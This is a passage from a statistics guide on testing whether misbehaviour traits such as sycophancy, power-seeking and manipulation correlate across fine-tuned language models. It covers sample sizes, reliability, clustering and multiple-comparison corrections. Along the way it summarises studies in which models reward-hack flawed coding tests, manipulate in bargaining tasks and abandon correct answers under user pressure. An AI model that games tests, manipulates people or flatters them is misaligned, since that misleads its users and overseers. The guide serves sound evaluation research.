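The share due to bias can be large even when the bias itself is not. The proprietary models' typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion. Their forward and reverse averages still correlated positively, though more weakly than those of the open models. This suggests that the share is large partly because the proprietary models differ little in the traits, but ten models are too few to be sure. Among the open models, bias fell only slightly as size increased, and the trend was not significant for any trait.

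### Why a biased test looks reliable

Meyer and colleagues then compared 29 tests, adding 24 measures of risk-taking to the five personality scales. Some were questionnaires and others were tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. The more evenly a test mixed forward and reverse items, the lower the correlations between its items after reverse scoring. Across the tests, the proportion of reverse items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 in people. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on tests keyed entirely or almost entirely in one direction, but around zero or below on balanced tests, with a low of −0.52 on one behavioural task.

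Response bias explains both results. If every item is forward-keyed, a model that tends to pick high numbers scores high on all of them, so the items correlate positively and alpha rises. On a balanced test, reverse scoring turns the same tendency into high scores on half the items and low scores on the rest. Alpha can even fall below zero because oppositely keyed items then correlate negatively, and each item has slightly more of these than items with its own key (five versus four in a ten-item test).

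The usual correction for unreliability does not remove a correlation caused by shared bias. Suppose two forward-keyed questionnaires measure unrelated traits, each with an alpha of 0.95, and an identical bias accounts for 85 per cent of the repeatable variance between models on both. The scores will correlate at 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81, and Spearman's formula will raise this to 0.85, although the true correlation is zero. If one questionnaire were entirely reverse-keyed, the corrected correlation would be −0.85. Retesting would not reveal the problem either, because the bias is as repeatable as a trait.

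Real tests would probably show a smaller effect, since a model's bias varies between tests. Meyer and colleagues found that the bias was most stable within a single inventory or type of test, and less stable between self-reports and tasks. Balancing the keys on both tests would remove the false correlation in this example, because the bias would cancel within each score.

### From questionnaires to judged behaviour

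The figure of 81 to 90 per cent should not be applied to studies in which a judge rates free-text answers, because a model writing a paragraph has no rating scale on which to favour one end. The study also covered only personality and risk, and it tested different chat models in their default state. Variants deliberately trained towards sycophancy or power-seeking may differ much more in those traits, and bias would then account for a smaller share of the differences between them.

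Meyer and colleagues warn that behavioural tasks are "no refuge" from response bias, but their tasks had models choose between fixed options. The warning applies fairly directly to multiple-choice safety tests, where a variant that prefers option B regardless of its content could look power-seeking if B is usually the power-seeking choice.

Other response habits can affect free-text tests. A variant that refuses most requests will score low on many harmful traits, and one that complies with everything may score high on all of them. Researchers could adapt reverse keying to detect this. In half the power-seeking scenarios, the model would gain power by accepting an offer of wider access, and in the other half by refusing to hand access back. A compliant variant would look power-seeking in the first set and harmless in the second, whereas a power-seeking variant would score high in both. If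 both sets are scored for power-seeking, their scores would correlate positively across variants if the trait dominates and negatively if compliance does. For a trait such as deception, it is harder to write scenarios that reverse the habit without changing the trait.

If one judge scores every trait, its lasting dislike of a variant's style may raise all of that variant's scores. When Saccenti and colleagues simulated an error shared by a whole set of chemical measurements, every measurement contributed about equally to the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variance. In a trait battery, the same pattern could be mistaken for a general disposition to misbehave. Using a different judge for each trait would reduce this shared error, provided the judges do not all dislike the same styles.

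## How many fine-tuned variants does it take to detect a given correlation?

Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 takes about 30 variants if both trait tests are perfectly reliable, and about 85 if each has a reliability of 0.6. Weaker correlations can take hundreds. These figures assume that the errors in the two scores are uncorrelated and that every variant is an independent observation. Published comparisons of language models often include only six to fifteen models, and larger collections of variants tend to contain many that are closely related.

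### Fisher's z and the sample-size formula

A sample correlation r varies from study to study, and its spread depends on the true value. If the true correlation is 0.8, r has little room to come out higher and plenty of room to come out lower, so its distribution is lopsided. A transformation named after the statistician Ronald Fisher largely removes this problem:

z = atanh(r) = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

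Over repeated studies of n variants, z is roughly normal with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation. To find a 95 per cent interval for the correlation, researchers calculate z from r, add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and convert both ends back with the inverse function, tanh. For r = 0.50 and 24 variants, z is 0.549 and its standard error is 1/√21, or 0.218. The interval runs from 0.122 to 0.977 for z, and from 0.12 to 0.75 for the correlation. It excludes zero, so the study has detected a correlation, but that correlation could be weak or strong. Narrowing the interval to between 0.39 and 0.59 would take about 220 variants.

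The same standard error gives the sample size. At the two-sided 5 per cent level, a correlation is significant if z lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80 per cent of studies to pass that threshold, the true value of z has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting atanh(r) equal to (1.96 + 0.84)/√(n − 3) and solving for n gives

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(r))² + 3

For r = 0.5 the result is 29.01, which rounds up to 30. The last two columns of the table use correlations reduced by the attenuation formula.

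| True correlation | Variants needed, perfect tests | Both reliabilities 0.8 | Both reliabilities 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 | 1,225 | 2,179 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 305 | 543 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 135 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 47 | 85 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 23 | 43 |

Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of variants needed to detect it. Unreliable tests multiply that number by roughly one over the product of the two tests' reliabilities, which is 1.6 in the middle column and 2.8 in the last.

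The formula is a good approximation at these sample sizes. A true correlation of 0.5 has an expected value of 0.4 when both reliabilities are 0.8. For a correlation of 0.4, *Sample Size for Pearson's Correlation*, a help page for the statistics program StatsDirect, gives a power of 79.3 per cent with 46 pairs of observations and 80.2 per cent with 47. Raising the target to 90 per cent power would take 38 variants instead of 30 for a correlation of 0.5, and 113 instead of 85 for 0.3. A study that tests many pairs of traits needs a stricter significance threshold than 5 per cent, and therefore more variants than the table shows.

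### Significant results from small studies are too large

Low power makes a study more likely to miss real correlations, and it also inflates the observed values of those the study finds. With 24 variants, r has to reach 0.40 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.5 and both tests have a reliability of 0.6, the expected observed value is only 0.30, so a result is significant only if it exceeds that value by at least 0.10. The table shows the average excess among significant results.

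| Variants | Smallest significant r | Power | Average r among significant positive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 13% | 0.72 |
| 24 | 0.40 | 29% | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 86% | 0.32 |

With 24 variants, the average significant result is 0.51, close to the true correlation of 0.5, but only because two errors happen to cancel. Noise in the tests lowers the estimate, and selecting for significance raises it. Spearman's correction removes only the first error, so applying it gives 0.51/0.6 = 0.85. With ten variants, the corrected value would be 1.2, which is impossible for a correlation.

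Measurement noise makes observed correlations weaker than the true ones on average across all studies, whether or not their results are significant. This does not hold for the significant results alone, which are the ones researchers tend to publish and readers remember, so a correlation strong enough to show up in noisy data is not necessarily even stronger in reality. Larger studies reduce this problem, as does reporting every correlation in the battery regardless of its p-value.

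Dallas Card and colleagues showed in 2020 that many standard test sets in language research were too small to detect the improvements that papers claimed (recounted in Chandrahas, 2026, *evalci*). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites the same work as strong evidence that studies with test sets that small exaggerate effects. Those studies had too few test questions, but studies of trait correlations more often have too few models, and adding questions can't make up for that.

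### The unit of analysis

The n in the formula is the number of variants, not answers. Suppose researchers train ten variants and measure two unrelated traits in each, using 1,000 answers per trait. They could split each set of 1,000 answers into ten batches of 100, score each batch, and correlate the resulting 100 pairs of scores. If a single answer has a reliability of 0.05, each batch has a reliability of 0.84, so the 100 points form ten tight clusters, one per variant. Two unrelated traits will often correlate somewhat by chance across ten variants, and the extra points mostly repeat that chance correlation. A test that treats the points as independent would give a "significant" result in about half of such studies, instead of one in twenty.

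Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, defines it as counting observations as independent when they are not. The guide recommends counting at the level where the experiment is randomised again. For trained models, this is normally the training run. The guide's safe default is to summarise each independent run as one number before calculating anything else.

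Survey statisticians measure the damage with a design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives Leslie Kish's formula:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between clusters. The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect. This formula for the design effect applies to an average. For the correlation between two unrelated traits, the product of their intraclass correlations replaces ρ. In the example, the design effect is 1 + 0.84² × 9 = 7.4, so the 100 points are equivalent to about 14 independent ones. If the batches were measured perfectly, the 100 points would be equivalent to exactly 10.

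The effect can be large in real evaluations. Chandrahas reports earlier work in which standard errors that allowed for repeated answers to the same question were more than three times as large as the naive ones, which implies a design effect above nine. Nadaf calculates that treating every row as independent would have inflated the effective sample size of one measurement more than a hundredfold.

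Adjusting the standard errors for clustering works badly with few models. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the usual adjustment needs about 50 clusters, and gives a false-positive rate of 8 to 12 per cent for a nominal 5 per cent test on panels of 11 to 20 models. Another reason to average first is that an ordinary correlation with one score per variant on each trait doesn't need this adjustment.

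Counting checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, as separate models also inflates n. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats all checkpoints of one run as repeated measurements of that run. If researchers save five checkpoints from each of ten runs, they have fifty models to test but still only ten independent training runs.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, takes its sample size from the number of training seeds, not from its 200 evaluation questions. Counting this way leaves a small sample, so an outcome that appears in none of eight runs could still have a true rate as high as 37 per cent.

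### "Shallow Beliefs": the same data counted by run

Jose and Stastny (2026) analysed one experiment at both levels in *Shallow Beliefs*. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of solving it. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned more broadly. Jose and Stastny tested whether they could prevent this broader misalignment by first training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as acceptable. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating.

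The documents appeared to work, since the model spoke well of reward hacking even under adversarial questioning. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. The confidence intervals in the main chart come from resampling evaluation answers pooled across runs. Jose and Stastny point out that this treats the answer as the unit of analysis and can understate the variation between runs.

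Their appendix reduces each run to a single score. Four runs with the documents scored from 0.37 to 0.55, and five without them scored from 0.25 to 0.36. A permutation test measures how often randomly relabelling the runs would produce a difference at least as large. There are 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine. Because the two groups' scores don't overlap, only the actual grouping gives a difference this large, so p = 1/126, or 0.008. With nine runs split this way, p can't be lower, however many answers the researchers collect from each run. When they dropped one of their three evaluations, p rose to 0.016.

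The finding holds under the stricter count, mainly because the effect is large, but the test covers only some of the possible variation. The four runs with documents seem to share a single document-trained starting model, so the result is weak evidence of what a second round of document training would do. All the runs also share one base model and one set of coding problems, which Jose and Stastny list as a limitation.

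Very small samples can make it impossible to reach significance at the 0.05 level. With three runs per condition, the six runs can be divided in 20 ways, so the smallest two-sided p-value from a permutation test is 2/20, or 0.10. Rank correlations have a similar limit. Four variants can be ordered in 24 ways, so even a perfect match between two rankings gives a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083.

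### Variants that share a recipe, dataset or base model

Separate training runs are not always independent observations. If 30 variants come from ten recipes with three seeds each, and the recipe accounts for 60 per cent of the variance in each trait score, the design effect for the correlation is 1 + 0.6² × 2 = 1.72. The 30 variants are then equivalent to about 17 independent ones. Testing the correlation as if all 30 were independent would give a false positive for unrelated traits roughly one time in seven. If the recipe accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, the 30 variants would be equivalent to between 11 and 12 independent ones.

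*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) is an example of this. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output seems unrelated to that trait. The study trained five students per condition with different seeds, but all five learned from one fixed dataset. The confidence intervals therefore leave out the variation that would come from having the teacher generate the data again. The study counts each trait the teacher passes on as one replication, which is a sensible way around the problem for its own purposes.

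How much a shared base model or dataset matters depends on the population that the correlation is meant to describe. If a developer will only ever fine-tune one base model, it doesn't matter that the variants share it, because every future variant will too. But if the claim is about language models in general, a hundred variants of one base model still sample only one base model, and a correlation among them may not appear among variants of another. The 104 variants in Domingues and colleagues' study come from eight base models and thirteen datasets, so their effective number is below 104 and depends on whether the base models or the datasets drive the correlation.

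A simple safeguard is to repeat the analysis after averaging the variants within each recipe, and again leaving out one dataset or base model at a time. If the correlation depends on a single family, it will change a lot.

### How published studies compare

Most studies that compare traits across language models use models from different developers instead of fine-tuned variants, but the same formula applies. The table shows what correlations a study of each size can detect.

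| Models | Smallest significant r | True correlation detected with 80% power | 95% interval around r = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.92 | −0.52 to 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.79 | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| 15 | 0.51 | 0.67 | −0.02 to 0.81 |
| 24 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.12 to 0.75 |

The second and third columns assume perfectly reliable scores or, equivalently, refer to the correlation between observed scores. Fisher's approximation is crude for six models, so the first row is only a guide.

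Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, collected 4,800 judgements from six models. The models had to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented, and in one condition the user then contradicted them. Jittham tested whether models that initially call most reviews genuine are less likely to abandon a correct answer when contradicted. The correlation was −0.16 (p = 0.77).

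Despite the thousands of judgements, the correlation is calculated from only six points, and its confidence interval runs from about −0.86 to 0.75. Jittham attributes the negative relationship mainly to GPT-4.1, which called 92.5 per cent of reviews genuine before any pressure. Without GPT-4.1, the published figures give a correlation of 0.54. The sign of the correlation is therefore uncertain, and Jittham rightly describes the pattern as not statistically robust.

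Six models are enough to detect the study's main result, though, because a consistent shift in an average takes far fewer models to detect than a correlation does. In every model, contradiction raised the share of reviews called genuine, by 4 to 15 points. The average rise calculated from the listed rates is 11.2 points (12.8 in the text), with a 95 per cent interval from about 7 to 15 when each model counts as one observation.

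Low correlations from small samples are as uncertain as high ones. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran 13,590 scenarios with six models, in tasks such as bargaining, debating and selling. They ranked the models by how often each one manipulated others in each of five tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.055, which they take to suggest that models have no stable tendency to manipulate.

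All ten correlations come from the same six models, so averaging them adds less precision than averaging ten independent correlations would. If we treat the five tasks as interchangeable, a rough 95 per cent interval for the average runs from −0.14 to 0.59. A stable tendency that carries over moderately well from task to task would fit these data. Some of the rankings may also be noisy, since one task had only 18 games per model in the condition used for ranking.

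The same paper shows how the unit of analysis can change a conclusion. Zaman and colleagues divided six tasks into those where the model misrepresents facts and those where it misrepresents its own future actions. Task difficulty was the strongest influence on manipulation in 17 of 18 model-task pairs of the first kind and in none of 18 of the second. But there are only three tasks of each kind, and when they allowed for this, p was 0.106. The paper describes the result as surviving the test. It misses the usual 0.05 threshold, though a comparison of three tasks with three could hardly have produced a lower p. The sixth task adds some support, because they registered their prediction for it in advance and all six models behaved as predicted.

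*Read and Ignore* (2026) compares how ten models act when left to themselves in an empty computing environment and in four public-service scenarios. The models' rankings in the two settings had a correlation of 0.79 for how often they produced something and 0.19 for how often they read the available records. With only ten models, the intervals around these correlations overlap widely (0.32 to 0.95 and −0.50 to 0.73), and a rough test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.1. The study has much stronger evidence that the models' reading rates changed between settings, by up to 54.7 percentage points.

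*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) is the best planned of these studies. The researchers adapted nine published measures of how persuasive a model is and ran them all on the same fifteen models. Before the main study, they tried each measure on five models, estimated how much of the variance lay between models, and chose the number of test items needed for a reliability of 0.90. Eight of the nine measures later passed the conventional minimum of 0.80.

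They chose fifteen models partly because *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) advises using at least ten to estimate how well two benchmarks agree. With fewer, the result depends heavily on which models are included. That advice suits benchmarks of similar abilities, where researchers expect very high correlations. As the table shows, a study with ten models would usually miss a correlation of 0.5.

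Dementaviciute and colleagues give the standard error of a single rank correlation near zero as about 0.27 and say that fifteen models are enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none. Their eight reliable measures agreed at 0.25 on average, with an interval over models from 0.00 to 0.50. Correcting for unreliability raised the average only to 0.29, so noisy measurement can't explain the weak agreement. Strong agreement is very unlikely, but the interval is too wide to show whether the average is nearer to zero or to 0.5. The fifteen models also come from only nine developers, and three are from Mistral, so they may provide somewhat less information than fifteen independent models would.

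Smaller subsets of models are much less informative. Among the five most advanced models, the average agreement between measures was 0.00, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.19. That interval appears to come from resampling test items, so it omits the uncertainty from the choice of models. Roughly accounting for having only five models would raise its upper end to nearly 0.5. The claim that the choice of measure largely determines how frontier models rank is plausible, but testing it requires more frontier models.

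### Dividing a budget between variants and answers

Researchers with a fixed budget can train more variants or test each one more thoroughly. Suppose the budget equals the cost of 30,000 scored answers, and training a variant costs as much as 300 scored answers. The battery has 20 traits, the true correlation between two of them is 0.5, and a single answer has a reliability of 0.05. That reliability means that if a yes-or-no trait appears in 20 per cent of answers on average, the variants' true rates have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

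If researchers collect *a* answers per trait, each variant costs 300 + 20*a*. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of each trait score, and Fisher's *z* gives the power.

| Answers per trait | Cost per variant | Variants | Reliability | Expected r | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 60 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 26% |
| 20 | 700 | 42 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 37% |
| 40 | 1,100 | 27 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 41% |
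| 80 | 1,900 | 15 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 32% |

Power peaks at between 30 and 40 answers per trait, with about 30 variants. With ten answers, the study has plenty of variants but can barely tell them apart, and with 80 it measures each variant well but has only 15 of them. Power is 41 or 42 per cent at 30, 35 and 40 answers, so a researcher who slightly misjudges the reliability of an answer loses very little power.

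The best number of answers per trait is approximately

a = (k + √(k² + 8kC/T)) / 2

where C is the cost of training a variant in answers, T is the number of traits, and k is the ratio of noise to true variance in a single answer. In this example k is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and C/T is 15, which gives 35. If training were free, the formula would reduce to a = k, the point at which reliability reaches one half. Expensive training justifies more careful testing of each variant, but even then the best reliability here is only about 0.65. A study designed to detect a correlation should therefore accept noisier scores than one designed to assess a particular model.

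Even with the best division of the budget, the study has less than a 50 per cent chance of detecting a strong correlation. Reaching 80 per cent power would take a budget equivalent to about 73,000 answers, nearly two and a half times as much. Power can also be raised without a larger budget. Dropping 18 of the 20 traits would allow 60 variants with 100 answers per trait, giving 92 per cent power for the remaining pair. Choosing prompts on which the variants differ more also helps a good deal. If a single answer had a reliability of 0.10 instead of 0.05, 42 variants with 20 answers per trait would give 61 per cent power.

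Reducing the computing needed for training helps less than one might expect. If training each variant used as much of the budget as 30 answers instead of 300, the budget would cover 69 variants with 20 answers per trait, and power would be 57 per cent. Fine-tuning small models can take very little computing. The subliminal-learning study ran about 1,094 rounds of data generation, fine-tuning and testing in 518 hours on consumer graphics cards, or roughly half an hour per round. When training takes so little computing, scoring the 20 traits uses most of the budget.

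### When to retrain a recipe instead of adding a new one

An auditor needs only one run per recipe and should add new recipes instead of repeating runs. For a developer, the choice between the two depends on λ, the reliability of a single run as a measure of its recipe.

If the number of runs is fixed, training every recipe twice halves the number of recipes but raises the reliability of each recipe's average from λ to 2λ/(1 + λ). In a large study, this increases power only if λ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. In a study of 30 runs, halving the number of recipes reduces power more, so the threshold falls to about one third. The table shows the power of 60 runs to detect a true correlation of 0.5, assuming the errors in the two traits are independent.

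| Reliability of one run | 60 recipes, 1 run each | 30 recipes, 2 runs each | 20 recipes, 3 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| 0.36 | 28% | 29% | 27% |
| 0.60 | 65% | 54% | 43% |

Retraining a recipe raises power only slightly at best and can reduce it a lot, so new recipes are the better default. One of two common exceptions is when recipes are expensive to create. If writing a new dataset costs as much as three training runs and λ is 0.6, a budget of 120 runs would pay for 30 recipes trained once or 24 trained twice. The second plan has 44 per cent power, compared with 36 per cent for the first.

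The other exception is when a seed shifts both traits together, which creates a false correlation. Measuring each trait in a separate run removes it, and that benefit matters far more than the small change in power.

Some training procedures are unstable enough to need repeats in any case. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained one configuration of a Greek-language reasoning model three times. Two runs scored close to 76 and the third scored 68.7, a larger gap than the study found between any two recipes. The extra run overturned five conclusions in the draft. Detecting the study's largest recipe effect, 6.3 points, with 90 per cent power would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. But all three runs reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length. A recipe's seed variance can therefore be large for one trait and negligible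 for another, so λ has to be estimated for each trait.

A pilot with a few repeats gives only a rough estimate. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which measures how evenly speech-recognition models serve different groups, used six training runs to estimate the number of seeds needed for 80 per cent power. The estimates ranged from 1 to 94, depending on the group and the metric, and the paper describes them as accurate only to an order of magnitude. They also changed by more than a factor of two when the amount of training data changed. For a trait study, training a few recipes two or three times each should be enough to show whether λ is nearer to 0.2 or to 0.6, which can guide whether the rest of the budget goes to new recipes or to repeats.

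## How many correlations in a large trait battery arise by chance?

If 24 traits are unrelated, a study that correlates every pair will still find about 14 significant correlations. A battery of k traits contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is 276 for 24 traits, and each unrelated pair has a 1 in 20 chance of being significant at the 5 per cent level.

With 24 variants, any correlation above about 0.40 or below about -0.40 is significant at the 0.05 level. By chance alone, the largest positive correlation of the 276 will typically be near 0.56, and the largest in absolute value near 0.59. With reliabilities of 0.6, Spearman's correction would raise that 0.56 to 0.93. Training more variants makes chance correlations smaller, but just as many are significant because the threshold falls too. With 100 variants, the largest positive correlation is typically about 0.28, and about 14 pairs are still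 significant.

### Bonferroni and Holm

False positives are a problem even with a handful of tests. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. At least one of the six comparisons was significant in 19 per cent of the simulations. The probability of at least one false positive among all the tests is called the family-wise error rate.

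The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent cut-off by the number of tests. It brought the rate in that simulation down to 4 per cent. For 276 pairs the cut-off becomes 0.05/276, or 0.00018, and with 24 variants a correlation has to exceed about 0.69 to pass. The correction works regardless of how the tests are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities.

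Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on Bonferroni at no cost in assumptions:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), the next with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that fails, and keep only those before it.

To see why this is safe, suppose 200 of the 276 pairs are unrelated. By the Bonferroni argument, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that all 200 p-values for these pairs exceed 0.05/200. If they do, then when the procedure reaches the first unrelated pair, it has kept at most the 76 related pairs, so the cut-off is no higher than 0.05/200 and the procedure stops without keeping any unrelated pair.

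In Holm's example of ten tests, four effects are very large, two are moderate and four are absent. Holm's procedure detects both moderate effects 56.5 per cent of the time, compared with 43.9 per cent for Bonferroni. Holm concludes that it should always replace Bonferroni. But the gain is small in a large battery, because the cut-off rises only from 0.00018 to 0.00020 after 20 of 276 correlations have passed.

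### Benjamini-Hochberg

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed tolerating some false positives as long as they make up a small share of the results. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, counted as zero when there are none. Their procedure for keeping it at 5 per cent also starts from the sorted p-values:

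1. Compare the i-th smallest p-value with i × 0.05/m.
2. Find the largest i for which the p-value is at or below its cut-off.
3. Keep that result and every result with a smaller p-value, even one that missed its own cut-off.

The table runs the three procedures on ten p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
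| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without correction, six results are significant. Bonferroni and Holm keep two, and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps four.

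### Exploration and safety claims

The false discovery rate describes a list of results as a whole, not any single result on it. If a study reports 40 correlations at a rate of 5 per cent, on average at most about two are false, and those closest to the cut-off are the most likely to be false. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of a trial that compared two heart-attack treatments on 15 outcomes. The Bonferroni correction keeps three of the differences, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure adds a fourth, lower mortality, with a p-value of 0.0095. Benjamini and Hochberg consider the mortality claim supported. But a doctor who cares mainly about mortality is relying on that one result, which has the largest p-value of the four, and the 5 per cent guarantee does not apply to it individually.

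A few false positives are acceptable in exploratory work, since a later study can rule them out. *Identifying the Complete Correlation Structure in Large-Scale High-Dimensional Data Sets* (2023) calls it unnecessarily strict to guard against even one when the goal is to map a whole correlation structure. Holm's procedure suits a claim that someone will act on, for example by using a sycophancy test in place of a power-seeking test because the two traits rise together. A single study can use both approaches. *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (2025), which compares people's questionnaire scores with their Reddit activity, applies Bonferroni to a few planned correlations and Benjamini-Hochberg to a much larger exploratory set.

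None of these procedures protects against wrongly concluding that two traits are *unrelated*, and a stricter correction makes that mistake easier because fewer real correlations reach significance. *ProactBench* (2026) comes close to making it. The paper calculates 36 correlations between benchmarks across 16 models, of which 33 are significant both without correction and after Benjamini-Hochberg, and 26 after Holm. None of the correlations for Recovery, one of its scores, survives Holm, and the paper treats this as statistical support for the view that Recovery measures something different from existing benchmarks. With 16 models, however, the seven correlations that Holm removed must lie between about 0.50 and 0.65, which is not small. To support a claim of no relationship, a confidence interval would have to exclude correlations large enough to matter.

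### Correlations in one matrix are not independent

All 23 correlations that involve sycophancy use the same sycophancy scores. Suppose sycophancy is unrelated to both deception and manipulation, but those two correlate at 0.8. If the most sycophantic variants happen to be deceptive, they will probably be manipulative too. Over repeated studies, the two chance correlations with sycophancy will correlate at about 0.8. False positives therefore tend to come in groups. On average, 5 per cent of the unrelated pairs will still be false positives, but some studies will find hardly any and others will find a cluster that looks like a meaningful pattern. Strong correlations also limit the values other correlations can take. If A correlates at 0.9 with both B and C, then B and C must correlate at 0.62 or more.

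The Bonferroni and Holm corrections are valid however the tests depend on one another. Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended it to a form of positive dependence, in which a high value of one test statistic makes high values of the others more likely. The correlations in a matrix don't necessarily meet this condition, but *Benchmarking Brain Connectivity Graph Inference* (2025) notes that researchers regularly use Benjamini-Hochberg on them anyway.

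For every other kind of dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide each cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. The divisor is 2.9 for ten tests and 6.2 for 276. This version keeps only one of the ten results in the table, fewer than Bonferroni does. The extra caution is often unnecessary. Benjamini and Yekutieli call the dependence that produces the worst case for a closely related test "quite bizarre".

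*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) sent 60 models the same conversations, in which a user keeps pushing for something the model should not say or do. It then tested whether each of 17 ways of resisting or giving in was more typical of some developers' models than others'. Almost half of the 136 pairs of behaviours were negatively correlated, partly because a model that resists in a conversation cannot also give in. These negative correlations were a good reason to use the cautious version of Benjamini-Hochberg. With it, six behaviours differed significantly between developers, compared with seven under the ordinary version.

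### A permutation test of the largest correlation

Parikh estimated the effect of chance by assigning the developers' names to models at random. Differences between these randomly assigned developers still accounted for 16 per cent of the variance in a behaviour on average, and for more than 26 to 28 per cent in one shuffle out of 20. Differences between the real developers therefore have to account for more than 26 to 28 per cent of the variance to be distinguished from chance at the 5 per cent level.

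The same method gives a cut-off for a whole correlation matrix:

1. Subtract from each trait score the average for variants with the same base model and training method.
2. Calculate all 276 correlations and record the largest, ignoring the sign.
3. Shuffle the scores on each trait among variants with the same base model and training method, using a different random order for every trait.
4. Recalculate all 276 correlations and record the largest again.
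5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 999 times.
6. Sort the recorded maxima from the shuffled data. Any original correlation above their 95th percentile is significant, with a family-wise error rate of about 5 per cent.

Every shuffle produces a full matrix in which the correlations share columns as they do in the real one, so the method accounts for that overlap without a formula. Shuffling also preserves each trait's distribution, which helps when most variants score zero on a rare behaviour and standard p-values are unreliable. For roughly normal scores from 24 variants of one base model, the cut-off will be close to the Bonferroni value of 0.69.

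Step 3 shuffles every trait separately, which destroys the real correlations between traits as well as the chance ones and normally makes the cut-off slightly too strict. Researchers interested in a single trait can get a more accurate cut-off by shuffling only that trait and leaving the other 23 columns intact. For 24 variants, the cut-off then falls between 0.40, if the other traits are nearly identical to each other, and 0.59, if they are unrelated.

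The variants must stay within their groups because shuffling assumes that, if the traits were unrelated, any variant could equally well have had any other's score. Variants of different base models violate this assumption. Suppose a study has twelve variants of each of two base models, and the second model's variants average two standard deviations higher on both sycophancy and power-seeking. Even if the traits are unrelated within each model's variants, the pooled correlation will be about 0.5. Shuffling across both groups would treat this correlation as evidence from 24 variants, although it comes from a single difference between two base models.

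Hunter and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B tended to shift in the same directions whatever trait they fine-tuned it towards. On their standardised scale, it moved on average 0.72 towards claiming to be sentient and 0.99 away from caring about the user. If another base model shifted less, pooling their data would make these two traits look negatively related. For their analysis of trait clusters, Hunter and colleagues kept the base models separate and subtracted each training method's average.

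Runs of the same recipe also resemble each other, so shuffling them across recipes makes the chance correlations look too small. A developer should first average the runs of each recipe, then shuffle those averages within each base model. Shuffling runs within a recipe tests only whether the random seed changes two traits together.

A p-value from shuffling cannot be lower than 1 divided by one more than the number of shuffles. This is not a problem for the test of the largest correlation, which needs only one p-value. But researchers who calculate a permutation p-value for each of 276 pairs and then apply Bonferroni need at least 5,519 shuffles before any result can be significant at the 0.05 level. In Chandrahas's comparison of nine models on MMLU, five of the eight gaps between neighbouring models have the same corrected p-value, 0.0036, which is the lowest possible for 36 comparisons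 and about 10,000 shuffles.

### The cost in variants

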